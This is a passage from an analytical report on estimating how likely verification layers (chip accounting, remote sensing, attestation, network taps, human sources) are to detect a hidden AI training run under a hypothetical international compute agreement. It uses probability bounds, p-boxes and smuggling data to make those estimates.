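P can equal either bound, so tightening the range requires more information. It equals the lower bound if the weaker layers detect only what the strongest layer also detects, and the upper bound if the layers overlap as little as their probabilities allow.

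When each pᵢ is itself a range, the analyst again uses the lower bounds for the lower end and the upper bounds for the upper end. For the hidden data center, the largest single lower bound is 0.3, from chip accounting, and the upper bounds sum to 2.3, so the range is 0.30 to 1. For the declared site, the network taps supply a lower bound of 0.5 and the upper bounds sum to 2.5, so the range is 0.50 to 1.

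Dropping the independence assumption lowers the bottom of the range for the hidden data center from 0.50 to 0.30 and barely changes the top. At 0.30, remote sensing and human sources add nothing because they never detect a facility that chip accounting misses.

Reaching the upper bound of 1 would require layers that compensate for each other almost perfectly, so the bound does not mean that anyone expects certain detection. The layers may compensate to some extent. For example, if Arden put its data center underground to avoid satellites, it would need more construction workers, and one of them might talk. But the same planners would try to deal with both risks, so it would be optimistic to assume that every success against one layer exposed Arden to another.

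### Common causes

The Fréchet bounds cover every possible relationship between the layers, including some that nobody has reason to expect. An analyst who can name what would make the layers fail together can include it in the calculation instead of using these bounds. The simplest example is a common cause, a single event that disables every layer at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

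Let c be the probability that the common cause is present. If it is, nothing detects the violation. If it is absent, the layers are independent. The detection probability is then

P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)].

Boral's analysts put c between 0 and 0.3, an invented range like the others. P falls as c rises, so the lower bound uses c = 0.3 and the upper bound uses c = 0. For the hidden data center, the lower bound is 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35, and the upper bound stays at 0.99. For the declared site, the range is 0.42 to 1.00.

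Possible common causes include a shared supplier, a flaw in shared cryptography and an insider.

- **A shared supplier.** If one company made both the attestation hardware and the processors in the network taps, a single backdoor could defeat both layers. Similarly, if the network taps and analog sensors that Baker and colleagues describe sent their data to the same trusted computers, Arden would have to compromise only one facility.
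- **A cryptographic flaw.** If attestation and the network taps used the same cryptographic method and Arden found a weakness in it, Arden could forge the attestation reports and alter the taps' records.
- **An insider.** A member of Boral's own verification agency could tell Arden when satellites pass overhead, which chip shipments the accountants will check and who has been talking to Boral. This is the likeliest of the three to disable every layer on the hidden route.

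Software can also be a shared cause of failure across layers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying N-version programming again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. If one language model wrote the monitoring software for several layers, analysts should not assume that the programs have different faults.

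Few causes would disable every layer. A cryptographic flaw would not stop an engineer at the declared site from reporting a violation. If human sources still worked when attestation and the taps did not, the lower bound for that route would be 0.45 instead of 0.42. The gain is small because human sources have a lower bound of only 0.1.

The analysts also have to avoid counting the common cause twice. The formula applies if each layer's range describes how well the layer works when the common cause is absent, which is how Boral's analysts use their ranges. Attestation's lower bound of 0.1 then covers attacks on that layer alone, and c covers any attack that would also defeat the others. If the ranges already allowed for the common cause, the analysts would have to divide each pᵢ by 1 − c before combining them. With c = 0.3, the lower bound for the hidden data center would then be 0.46 instead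 of 0.35.

Unlike the Fréchet bounds, the 0.35 figure is only as reliable as the list of causes behind it. Making the list is useful in any case, because Boral can act on it. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways that parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than simply adding spares and hoping that they fail separately. Boral could likewise buy from different suppliers, use unrelated cryptographic methods and ensure that no official knows the details of every layer.

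### Partial knowledge of dependence

An analyst often knows something about how layers are related, but not enough to specify an exact model. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) compares how a result changes with the amount of such knowledge. Its example is a border inspector choosing how many animals to test before admitting an imported herd. The inspector doesn't know how common the disease is, how much an outbreak would cost or exactly how accurate the test is.

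Iskandar ran the model under eleven sets of assumptions. In some, the uncertain quantities were independent. In others, Iskandar linked them with a copula, a function that joins the separate distributions of several quantities into one joint distribution and so specifies a particular form of dependence. The rest left some of the dependence open, and a computer searched for the arrangements that gave the highest and lowest results.

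When all the quantities were assumed to be independent, the probability that the expected loss exceeded 3 million was between 0 and 0.477. Making no assumption about how the disease rate was related to the cost of an outbreak raised the upper bound to 0.502, while specifying that relationship with a copula lowered it to 0.464. The highest upper bound, 0.525, came from making no assumption about how those two quantities were related to the accuracy of the test. The lower bound hardly moved in any of the eleven cases. Iskandar concludes that independence is a substantive assumption that needs to be defended, not used as a default.

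The changes in the herd example are modest, but dependence matters more to Boral because a violation goes undetected only when every layer misses it. The table shows how each extra piece of knowledge would narrow the range for the hidden data center if there were no common cause. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the analysts can defend | Range |
|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0.30 to 1 |
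| The layers are at least as likely to miss together as independent layers would be | 0.30 to 0.99 |
| Human sources miss independently of the other two layers | 0.37 to 0.99 |
| The correlation between misses by remote sensing and chip accounting is at most 0.3 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| All three layers are independent | 0.50 to 0.99 |

The second row rules out layers that compensate for each other, which limits only the upper end of the range and so barely helps Boral. The lower end rises when the analysts can limit how strongly the layers fail together. In the third row, remote sensing and chip accounting could still overlap completely, so their joint chance of a miss could be as high as 0.7. Human sources are independent of both and have a 0.9 chance of a miss, so the chance that all three miss is at most 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the lower bound becomes 0.37.

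The fourth row uses a standard formula. If two layers miss with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the probability that both miss is

q₁q₂ + ρ√[q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)].

If two layers miss a violation with probabilities q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.7, and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the probability that both miss it is about 0.615. Multiplying by 0.9, the probability that human sources miss it, gives about 0.55, so the probability of detection is about 0.45.

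A limit on correlation needs evidence just as much as a limit on a detection probability does. The best evidence would come from trials in which a test team faces several layers at once and analysts record which layers miss the same attempts. Separate trials of each layer cannot show this. Iskandar offers no method for choosing a copula and notes that ways of asking experts about dependence are still underdeveloped.

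Analysts who cannot justify a single copula can also work with a set of them. Montes, Miranda and colleagues (2015), in *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting*, prove that combining two p-boxes with such a set always produces a consistent joint p-box, though some joint p-boxes cannot be produced this way. In practice, many analysts will calculate only the two extremes, independence and unknown dependence. Troffaes and Destercke (2011), in *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling*, derive explicit formulas for both, while the cases in between usually require a computer search.

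### The weakest route

So far each evasion route has its own range. Baker and colleagues combine routes with a simple rule: an evader who wants to minimize the chance of being caught will choose the route with the lowest detection probability, so the regime's detection probability equals that of its weakest route. If P₁ to Pₘ are the probabilities for m routes,

P(regime) = min(P₁, …, Pₘ).

Making any route harder to use cannot lower the minimum, so the regime's lower bound is the smallest of the routes' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the smallest of their upper bounds.

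| Assumption about the layers | Hidden data center | Misuse of a declared site | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| Unknown dependence | 0.30 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Independent apart from a common cause | 0.35 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.35 to 0.99 |

Boral's analysts adopt a range of 0.35 to 0.99 for the regime. They reject full independence because they can name events that would disable several layers, but they see no reason to think the weaker layers add nothing.

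The hidden data center sets both ends of this range, but it is not certain to be the safer route for Arden. The ranges for the two routes overlap, so misusing a declared site would be safer if attestation and the taps worked poorly while the layers against hidden sites worked well. Arden may know which route is safer even though Boral does not. If Arden guesses wrong, its chance of detection is higher than the rule predicts, so the rule is cautious in this respect.

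In another respect it is too generous to the regime, because it ignores the small violations on several routes that Baker and colleagues warn about. Suppose a full-sized run would have a detection probability of 0.6 on either of two routes. If a run of half the size has a probability of only 0.3 on each, and the routes are independent, an evader who splits the work lowers the total probability of detection from 0.6 to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. If the probability for each half were 0.4, the total would be 0.64 and splitting would be a mistake. Whether splitting helps depends on how quickly detection gets harder as the violation shrinks. For Arden, two sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents would each fall below the size at which satellites begin to recognize data centers reliably, so Boral should treat a divided run as a separate route with its own range.

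The list of routes must also be complete. Unlike an extra layer, which can only raise the detection probability for a route, an extra route can only lower the figure for the regime, and a route nobody has thought of may be the weakest. Baker and colleagues reduce this risk by working backward from what the verifier has to establish. The verifier must confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the computations the other side described, and that those models, data and code have the required properties. It must also confirm that all the computing power in known data centers is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Any large violation would make at least one of these claims false. The two routes in the Arden example look coarse compared with this list. For instance, scattered chips would be much harder to see from above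 than one hidden building.

### Path analysis in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and have developed a more detailed method for it, called acquisition path analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state could obtain weapons material in many ways, such as enriching undeclared uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors use the analysis to identify these ways systematically and to help decide which to concentrate on.

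*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) describes a formal version. The analyst draws a network in which each point is a form of nuclear material and each arrow is a process that turns one form into another. A computer then finds every plausible path through the network to material usable in a weapon, and the analyst ranks the paths. Finally, the analyst treats the state and the inspectors as players in a game and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

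For an AI agreement, the points might be chips, a working data center and a trained model, and the arrows might be smuggling, construction and training. Such a network would show the step at which each layer could detect something. Chip accounting might detect that chips are missing, and remote sensing might detect the building they go into. The network would also show mixed paths that do not fit neatly into either of Boral's two routes. For example, Arden could move chips from a declared data center to a hidden one.

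Baker and colleagues' rule takes the verification regime as fixed and lets only the evader choose a strategy. Letting the inspectors choose as well changes the answer. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) treats the illegal paths as the state's possible strategies and gives the inspectors their own, so the value of a verification measure depends on how both sides would respond to it.

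Suppose Boral has one extra inspection team, which adds 0.3 to the detection probability of whichever route it covers. Without the team, the lower bounds for independent layers are 0.50 for a hidden data center and 0.60 for a declared site. If Boral always sends the team to search for hidden sites, the probability of detecting one rises to 0.80, but Arden will misuse a declared site instead and face a probability of 0.60. If Boral always sends the team to declared sites, Arden will build a hidden one and face 0.50. Boral does better by choosing at random, with a two-thirds chance of searching for hidden sites. The detection probability is then 0.50 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.70 for a hidden site and 0.60 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.70 for a declared one, so Arden has no weaker route to exploit.

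This version assumes that Arden cares only about avoiding detection. A real state would also consider each path's cost, the time it takes and the penalty for being caught, all of which are uncertain. Time estimates are especially open to bias.

Researchers have tried the method beyond routine safeguards. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues) describes a November 2014 exercise that tested whether a similar approach could work for arms control, where the parties have less information about each other. The IAEA is still developing its own tools for path analysis, and *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) presents such software from the agency and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

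Boral could use the network and the random inspections without adopting the whole method. But the benefit of random inspections depends on secrecy. If an insider told Arden where the team was going each time, Arden could always choose the other route, and the detection probability would fall from 0.70 to between 0.50 and 0.60.

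## Bounding how much could be hidden and how long detection takes

Boral's range of 0.35 to 0.99 applies to a run on 10,000 H100-equivalents and a 12-month time limit. Arden can choose a different size and pace. A smaller stock of hidden chips would be harder to find, and a faster project might finish before Boral noticed it.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the size of violation at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect that inspectors could still monitor known chips, and follow new ones from the factory, even if much smaller amounts of computing power were forbidden. Searches for chips that are already hidden would fail sooner, because many more buildings could hold a small facility. They also note that the computing power needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time. A regime that can find the smallest worrying facility today may therefore be unable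 to do so in a few years.

Boral's analysts need bounds on how much computing power Arden could hide and how long Boral would take to detect a violation. A p-box suits both because its two curves give a range of probabilities for every amount or deadline, so the analysts do not have to pick one in advance.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

No state has yet hidden chips from an AI agreement, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions that the United States has placed on sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power.

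Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates of the same total. One follows chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing, and two cases account for about 90 percent of them. Epoch AI lowered this number to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion had come to light, with a median of 25 percent. (A note in the same report gives the range as 10 to 60 percent.) The median draws on evidence about other offenses, such as tax evasion and corporate fraud.

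The assumed detection rate has a large effect on the estimated total. If we take the allegations at face value, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, but only 375,000 at 80 percent.

The other estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

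| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Lower end of 90% interval | Median | Upper end of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 180,000 | 530,000 | 1.6 million |
| Resale | 230,000 | 700,000 | 2.3 million |
| Combined | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by drawing random values from both distributions and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. Its report acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval. An extreme value from one estimate is usually averaged with a more ordinary value from the other. But if one of the methods is badly wrong, averaging does not correct the error, and the narrower interval makes the result look more certain than it is.

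Other evidence also supports large-scale smuggling but doesn't establish the total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 1.5 gigawatts is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's interval. Newer chips that do more work per watt would raise that number. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate may also include chips that arrived after 2025.

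### Building a p-box from three numbers

Suppose an analyst has only the three published figures for the combined estimate. The analyst assumes that 5 percent of the probability lies below the 90 percent interval and 5 percent above it, but assumes nothing else about the shape of the distribution. The median then splits the 90 percent inside the interval into two halves of 45 percent.

| Smuggled total, in H100-equivalents | Probability |
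|---|---|
| Below 290,000 | 5% |
| 290,000 to 660,000 | 45% |
| 660,000 to 1.6 million | 45% |
| Above 1.6 million | 5% |

Under the published figures, the total has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 1.6 million and a 45 percent chance of falling between 660,000 and 1.6 million. That 45 percent could lie entirely below one million or entirely above it, so the chance that the total exceeds one million is between 5 and 50 percent. Repeating the calculation for every possible total produces the p-box, whose two curves rise in steps and touch at the three published figures.

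A lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail, would give a chance of about 21 percent with the same three figures. Most of that precision comes from the choice of curve. Epoch AI's simulation could also give an exact figure, but it would depend on all the guesses about dealers and detection rates built into the model.

If Epoch AI also published a 75th percentile and it was below one million, the upper bound would drop from 50 percent to 25 percent. But if we did not assume that the interval is central, the lower bound would drop to zero, because the whole 10 percent outside the interval could lie below 290,000.

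The p-box barely limits the average until the analyst sets a lowest and a highest possible total. The lowest is zero. The highest is the world's stock, about 22 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's statement that 660,000 was roughly 3 percent of it. With these limits, the average lies between 0.5 and 2.1 million. About half of the 2.1 million comes from the 5 percent of probability above 1.6 million, so anyone who uses an average should explain where the highest possible total came from.

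An analyst who cannot decide between the diversion and resale estimates can build a p-box for each and keep the outermost curves. The chance of exceeding one million is still between 5 and 50 percent. For two million, the outermost curves give a range of 0 to 50 percent, while the combined figures give at most 5 percent because averaging hides the disagreement between the two estimates.

Epoch AI's median lies within the intervals from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the think tank's model for its resale estimate, so an error in that model could affect all three.

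### From smuggled chips to usable chips

A country's smuggled chips are held by different owners, so its government cannot treat them as a single stockpile. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips along several routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Epoch AI cites a dealer whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a broker who arranged a $120 million order for an electrical appliance company. To use such chips for a secret training run, the government would have to find the owners, take or rent the chips, and connect them, and each step could leave evidence.

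A violator might also have chips that were not smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about two-thirds of China's computing power came from legal imports and domestic production, and a government could divert some of that. It could also rent computing power abroad, which the estimate excludes. The smuggled total is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what is available for a violation.

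Ownership records leave a large gap as well. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, counted in chips, is 466,000. That is about a tenth of the untraced total, so the records are too coarse to confirm or rule out smuggling on that scale.

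A state could hide more chips than the 22 percent without a traced owner, because knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. For example, a government could order a well-known company to move its chips to a secret site.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the problem would stop growing if inspectors tracked every new chip. Boral would then have to find only the chips that Arden had hidden before the agreement began.

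### A model of covert projects

Boral would learn more from an estimate of how much computing power a state could gather for one secret project. A supplement to *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, models this for China. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

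The *Covert AI Projects* supplement estimates how much computing power a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that the effort begins one year before the agreement and that the United States carries out the proposed policies competently. In the July version, the 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power at the start of the agreement. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the team was still correcting the scenario and updating its supplements in late September, so anyone using the interval should check it in the current version.

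In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the percentage interval corresponds to about 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. Even the lower end is 20 times the size of Arden's run. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

If the interval is central, there is a 10 percent chance that the diverted share is above 1.4 percent. Without a median or an assumed distribution, the chance that it exceeds 1 percent could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. Hamamoto writes that, in the scenario, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. That confidence would have to come from the declarations and inspections that follow the agreement, because the two published figures alone cannot justify it.

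The estimate depends on both of its conditions. A state could gather more chips if it began diverting them three years ahead, or if its rival enforced the rules badly. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling was about 3 percent of the world's stock, above the top of the interval for covert projects. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's covers chips spread among many buyers under ordinary export controls, while the interval covers what a single project could obtain under much stricter ones. But an analyst who doubts that enforcement would improve so much should raise the top of the interval.

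In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argues that a covert project of this size would be too slow to matter. He says that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that states can declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. His argument depends partly on algorithms, because a secret project that copied better training methods could do more with the same chips. The scenario's agreement therefore favors progress through more computing power.

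The team has limited confidence in the model. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, writes that members had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks more work could improve the analysis significantly and might identify new ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

### A p-box for the time to detection

Smuggling cases also show why detection time needs its own estimate. Epoch AI notes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. An export-control agency can use a late discovery to punish the smuggler, but the same discovery may be useless to Boral.

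A simple model of timing uses a detection rate. If the rate is λ per year and stays constant, the chance of detection within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

A detection rate of 0.1 per year means about a 10 percent chance of detection each year. A rate of 1 means one detection per year on average, so the first could take more or less than a year.

Suppose Arden instead hides 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the number in the main example. Boral's analysts can narrow the rate for this smaller violation only to between 0.1 and 1 per year. The lowest and highest rates give the two curves of the p-box. These figures are invented and do not change the range of 0.35 to 0.99 for the larger run.

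| Time since the violation began | Chance of detection at a rate of 0.1 | Chance of detection at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 1 year | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 2 years | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 3 years | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The chance of detection is between 0.10 and 0.63 within one year, and between 0.26 and 0.95 within three years. The median time to detection could range from about eight months to seven years.

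The true curve stays inside the p-box even if the rate changes over time, as long as the rate stays between 0.1 and 1. The rate might fall once the building is finished and attracts less attention, or it might rise as more people learn the secret.

The bounds fail if the detection rate could be zero. Suppose there were a 0.3 chance that an insider had told Arden how to avoid every layer. Detection might never happen, and the lower curve would level off at 0.70 however long Boral waited. A lower bound above zero therefore requires evidence that at least one layer keeps working.

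The analysts should also record the model behind the curves. Suppose two years have passed without detection and Boral wants to know the chance of detection in the third. If the rate is constant, the answer is again between 0.10 and 0.63. Someone with only the p-box would have to answer 0 to 0.94, because the curves also allow detections to cluster just before or after the two-year mark.

### Detection before the violator gains its advantage

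Suppose Arden needs between six months and two years to train a useful military model on its 1,000 H100-equivalents. According to the table, the chance of detection before the model is ready ranges from 0.05, if the rate is 0.1 and Arden needs six months, to 0.86, if the rate is 1 and Arden needs two years.

Boral also needs time to respond. If it takes three months to confirm a detection and act on it, the useful period shrinks to between three and 21 months, and the range becomes 0.02 to 0.83.

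The time a violator needs can matter as much as the detection rate. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than a decade to turn about 1.5 percent of the world's computing power into a decisive advantage, according to Hamamoto, who cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. Over ten years, even a detection rate of 0.1 per year gives a 0.63 chance of detection, and a rate of 1 per year makes detection almost certain. A regime that looks weak against a six-month project could therefore be adequate against a ten-year one. However, the ten-year figure depends on slow progress in algorithms, and a state might want less than a decisive advantage.

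The same arithmetic shows how much the 12-month limit matters in the main example. Suppose each layer detects violations at a constant rate over time. If Arden could complete its run on 10,000 H100-equivalents in six months, the range for the regime would fall from 0.35–0.99 to about 0.20–0.91, even though each layer's detection rate would be unchanged.

### Combining p-boxes by slicing

The calculation for detection in time needed only the extreme values of each input. Analysts often have more information than that, and a method called slicing lets them use it. To combine two p-boxes, they

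1. cut each p-box into horizontal slices of equal probability
2. read off an interval for each slice, from its lowest value on the left-hand curve to its highest value on the right-hand curve
3. combine every slice of one p-box with every slice of the other, and work out the lowest and highest possible results
4. give each combination its share of the probability, and stack the resulting intervals to form a new p-box.

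In the p-box for time to detection, for example, the slice between probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 runs from 0.51 years on the fast curve to 6.9 years on the slow one. Taking the outer value at each end makes the interval slightly too wide, which keeps the final bounds conservative, and using thinner slices reduces the excess width.

A calculation with two slices can be done by hand. Suppose Boral wants to know whether Arden could secretly assemble 10,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts give a probability of 0.5 that Arden started collecting late and has an undeclared stock of 10,000 to 40,000, and 0.5 that it started early and has 60,000 to 200,000. They also give a probability of 0.5 that private owners hold the chips and Arden could use 5 to 15 percent of the stock, and 0.5 that the government holds them and Arden could use 50 to 80 percent. All these figures are invented.

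| Undeclared stock | Usable share | Usable H100-equivalents | Enough for the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 40,000 | 5% to 15% | 500 to 6,000 | No |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | 50% to 80% | 5,000 to 32,000 | Possibly |
| 60,000 to 200,000 | 5% to 15% | 3,000 to 30,000 | Possibly |
| 60,000 to 200,000 | 50% to 80% | 30,000 to 160,000 | Yes |

If the stock and the usable share are independent, each row has a probability of 0.25. Arden certainly has enough chips in one row and might have enough in two others, so the chance that it could equip the run is between 0.25 and 0.75.

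The two may well not be independent, because a government that started early would probably also hold the chips itself. If they always went together, only the "No" and "Yes" rows would be possible, and the chance would be exactly 0.5. If the analysts assumed nothing about the connection, they would also have to allow for the opposite pattern, in which only the two "Possibly" rows occur, and the range would be 0 to 1. With more slices, a computer can apply the Fréchet bounds to them to find the bounds for unknown dependence.

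### Repeated variables

Slicing can produce bounds that are much too wide if the same quantity appears more than once in a formula. The arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate unknown, so it can use a high value in one place and a low value in another.

Suppose Arden has declared 200,000 H100-equivalents and hidden h more, where h is between 10,000 and 200,000. The hidden share of its total is h / (h + 200,000). A program that treats the two appearances of h separately calculates a range from 10,000 / 400,000 to 200,000 / 210,000, or 0.025 to 0.95. Both endpoints are impossible because each uses two different values of h. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by h gives 1 / (1 + 200,000/h), where h appears only once. The same program then finds the correct range, 0.048 to 0.50.

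If no such rearrangement exists, the analyst can divide the range of the repeated quantity into small pieces, calculate the result for each piece, and combine the results. This helps because the quantity's separate appearances cannot differ by much within a small piece. If the result always rises or always falls as the quantity increases, the analyst only needs to calculate it at the two ends of the range.

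Two inputs with different names can also depend on the same variable. The range of 0.05 to 0.86 for detection in time treated Arden's detection rate and the speed of its project as unrelated. Both may depend on how careful Arden is, because a project that employs fewer people and moves equipment slowly is harder to notice but takes longer. If the most careful project had a detection rate of 0.1 and needed two years, the chance of detection in time would be 0.18. If the least careful had a rate of 1 and needed six months, the chance would be 0.39. If going faster always raised the chance of detection in time for the projects in between, the range would shrink to 0.18 to 0.39.

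Boral's analysts could use the narrower range only if they had evidence that Arden cannot be both fast and careful. A state with experienced engineers and a building prepared in advance might be both, in which case the lower bound would return to 0.05.

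## Choosing between a range and a single probability distribution

A range of 0.35 to 0.99 doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. Many statisticians would say that if Boral's analysts think 0.8 is more plausible than 0.35, they should include that opinion in the calculation. The usual method is to put a probability distribution over each layer's unknown detection probability and then compute an average. Such a distribution is called second-order because it assigns probabilities to probabilities.

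### The Bayesian case

Bayesians represent every uncertainty with probabilities. They would point out that the hidden data center's lower bound of 0.50, which assumes independent layers, is reached only if remote sensing, chip accounting and human sources are all at the bottom of their ranges. If the doubts about the three layers are largely unrelated, this combination is unlikely, and a range cannot express how unlikely it is.

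An average also makes decisions easier. Suppose a missed violation would cost Boral 100 units, and a new inspection program costs 5 units and would halve the chance of a miss. With an average miss probability of 0.13, the program saves an expected 6.5 units, so it is worth buying. With miss probabilities from 0.01 to 0.50, the expected savings range from 0.5 to 25 units, which could be less or more than the program costs, so Boral still has to decide.

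A second-order distribution can record the weight of evidence, which a single number leaves out. Suppose an analyst gives an untested layer a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, treating every detection probability as equally likely. The average is 0.5, and one detection in a trial would raise it to 0.67. After 50 detections in 100 trials, the average would again be 0.5, but one more detection would raise it only to 0.505. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this captures a real difference, but objects that it gives no reason to prefer the well-tested layer today. The probability of detecting a single violation depends only on the average, which is 0.5 for both layers.

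Single probabilities are also easier to grade than ranges. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An analyst who believes that a layer will detect a trial violation with probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.25 from reporting 0.9. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that analysts get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on an earlier theorem to show that no strictly proper score exists for sets of probabilities. An agency that wants to grade its analysts on test exercises therefore has a reason to ask them for single figures as well as ranges.

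Jon Williamson, a Bayesian philosopher, asks why anyone who distrusts an exact probability should trust two exact bounds. The same doubt could lead to ranges for the bounds, and then to ranges for the bounds of those ranges. The encyclopedia's practical answer is to add only as much detail as the problem needs. For Boral, moving a lower bound from 0.35 to 0.33 would rarely matter, but replacing the whole range with one high number could.

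### Averages for the hidden data center

If Boral's analysts give each layer on the hidden route a uniform distribution over its range and treat the three uncertainties as independent, the mean detection probability is 0.87, the same as the midpoints gave.

The averages of the three layers' squared miss probabilities are 0.243, 0.223 and 0.443, and their product is 0.0241. Subtracting 0.0173, the square of the mean miss probability, leaves a variance of 0.0068, so the spread, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.08. The lower bound of 0.50 is now more than four standard deviations below the mean, and a reader who sees "0.87, give or take 0.08" would be unlikely to guess that the same evidence allows it.

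Now suppose the three uncertainties are fully correlated, so that if remote sensing is at the 20th percentile of its range, chip accounting and human sources are also at the 20th percentile of theirs.

| Assumption about the three doubts | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of being below 0.8 | Chance of being below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.87 | 0.08 | 19% | 0.5% |
| All at the same percentile | 0.83 | 0.14 | 37% | 10% |

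The mean falls only slightly, and no other dependence between the uncertainties would lower it further if each layer kept its uniform distribution. But the chance that detection is below 0.6 rises about twentyfold, even though the evidence on each layer is the same in both rows. Simulation software usually treats inputs as independent unless the user specifies otherwise, so an analyst can get the first row without choosing to assume independence.

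Both rows leave out the common cause that could disable every layer. If the analysts give its probability a uniform distribution from 0 to 0.3, independent of the other uncertainties, the means fall to 0.74 and 0.70.

### Doubts shared across layers

The effect is clearest with two layers that each detect a violation with probability 0.1 or 0.9. The analyst thinks both values are equally likely, so each layer's average detection probability is 0.5.

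The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier mix of careless and careful violations. The pair detects the violation with probability 0.75 if the quality of one layer is unrelated to the quality of the other, but only 0.59 if the layers are always both good or both poor. An analyst who knows nothing about the link must also consider the case in which one layer is good exactly when the other is poor, which gives a probability of 0.91.

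The assumption matters more as layers are added. Ten such layers would detect a violation with probability 0.999 if the quality of each layer were independent of the others, but 0.83 if the layers were either all good or all poor. In the second case, there is a 50 percent chance that all ten are poor.

These layers still miss independently once their true detection probabilities are fixed. A single unknown fact can create a shared doubt by affecting several estimates, even without the kind of event that disables several layers at once in a common-cause failure. Arden's skill at concealment is such a fact, since a state that hides buildings well may also screen its staff well. The estimates could also share an error if the same team set all the ranges and was too optimistic about each.

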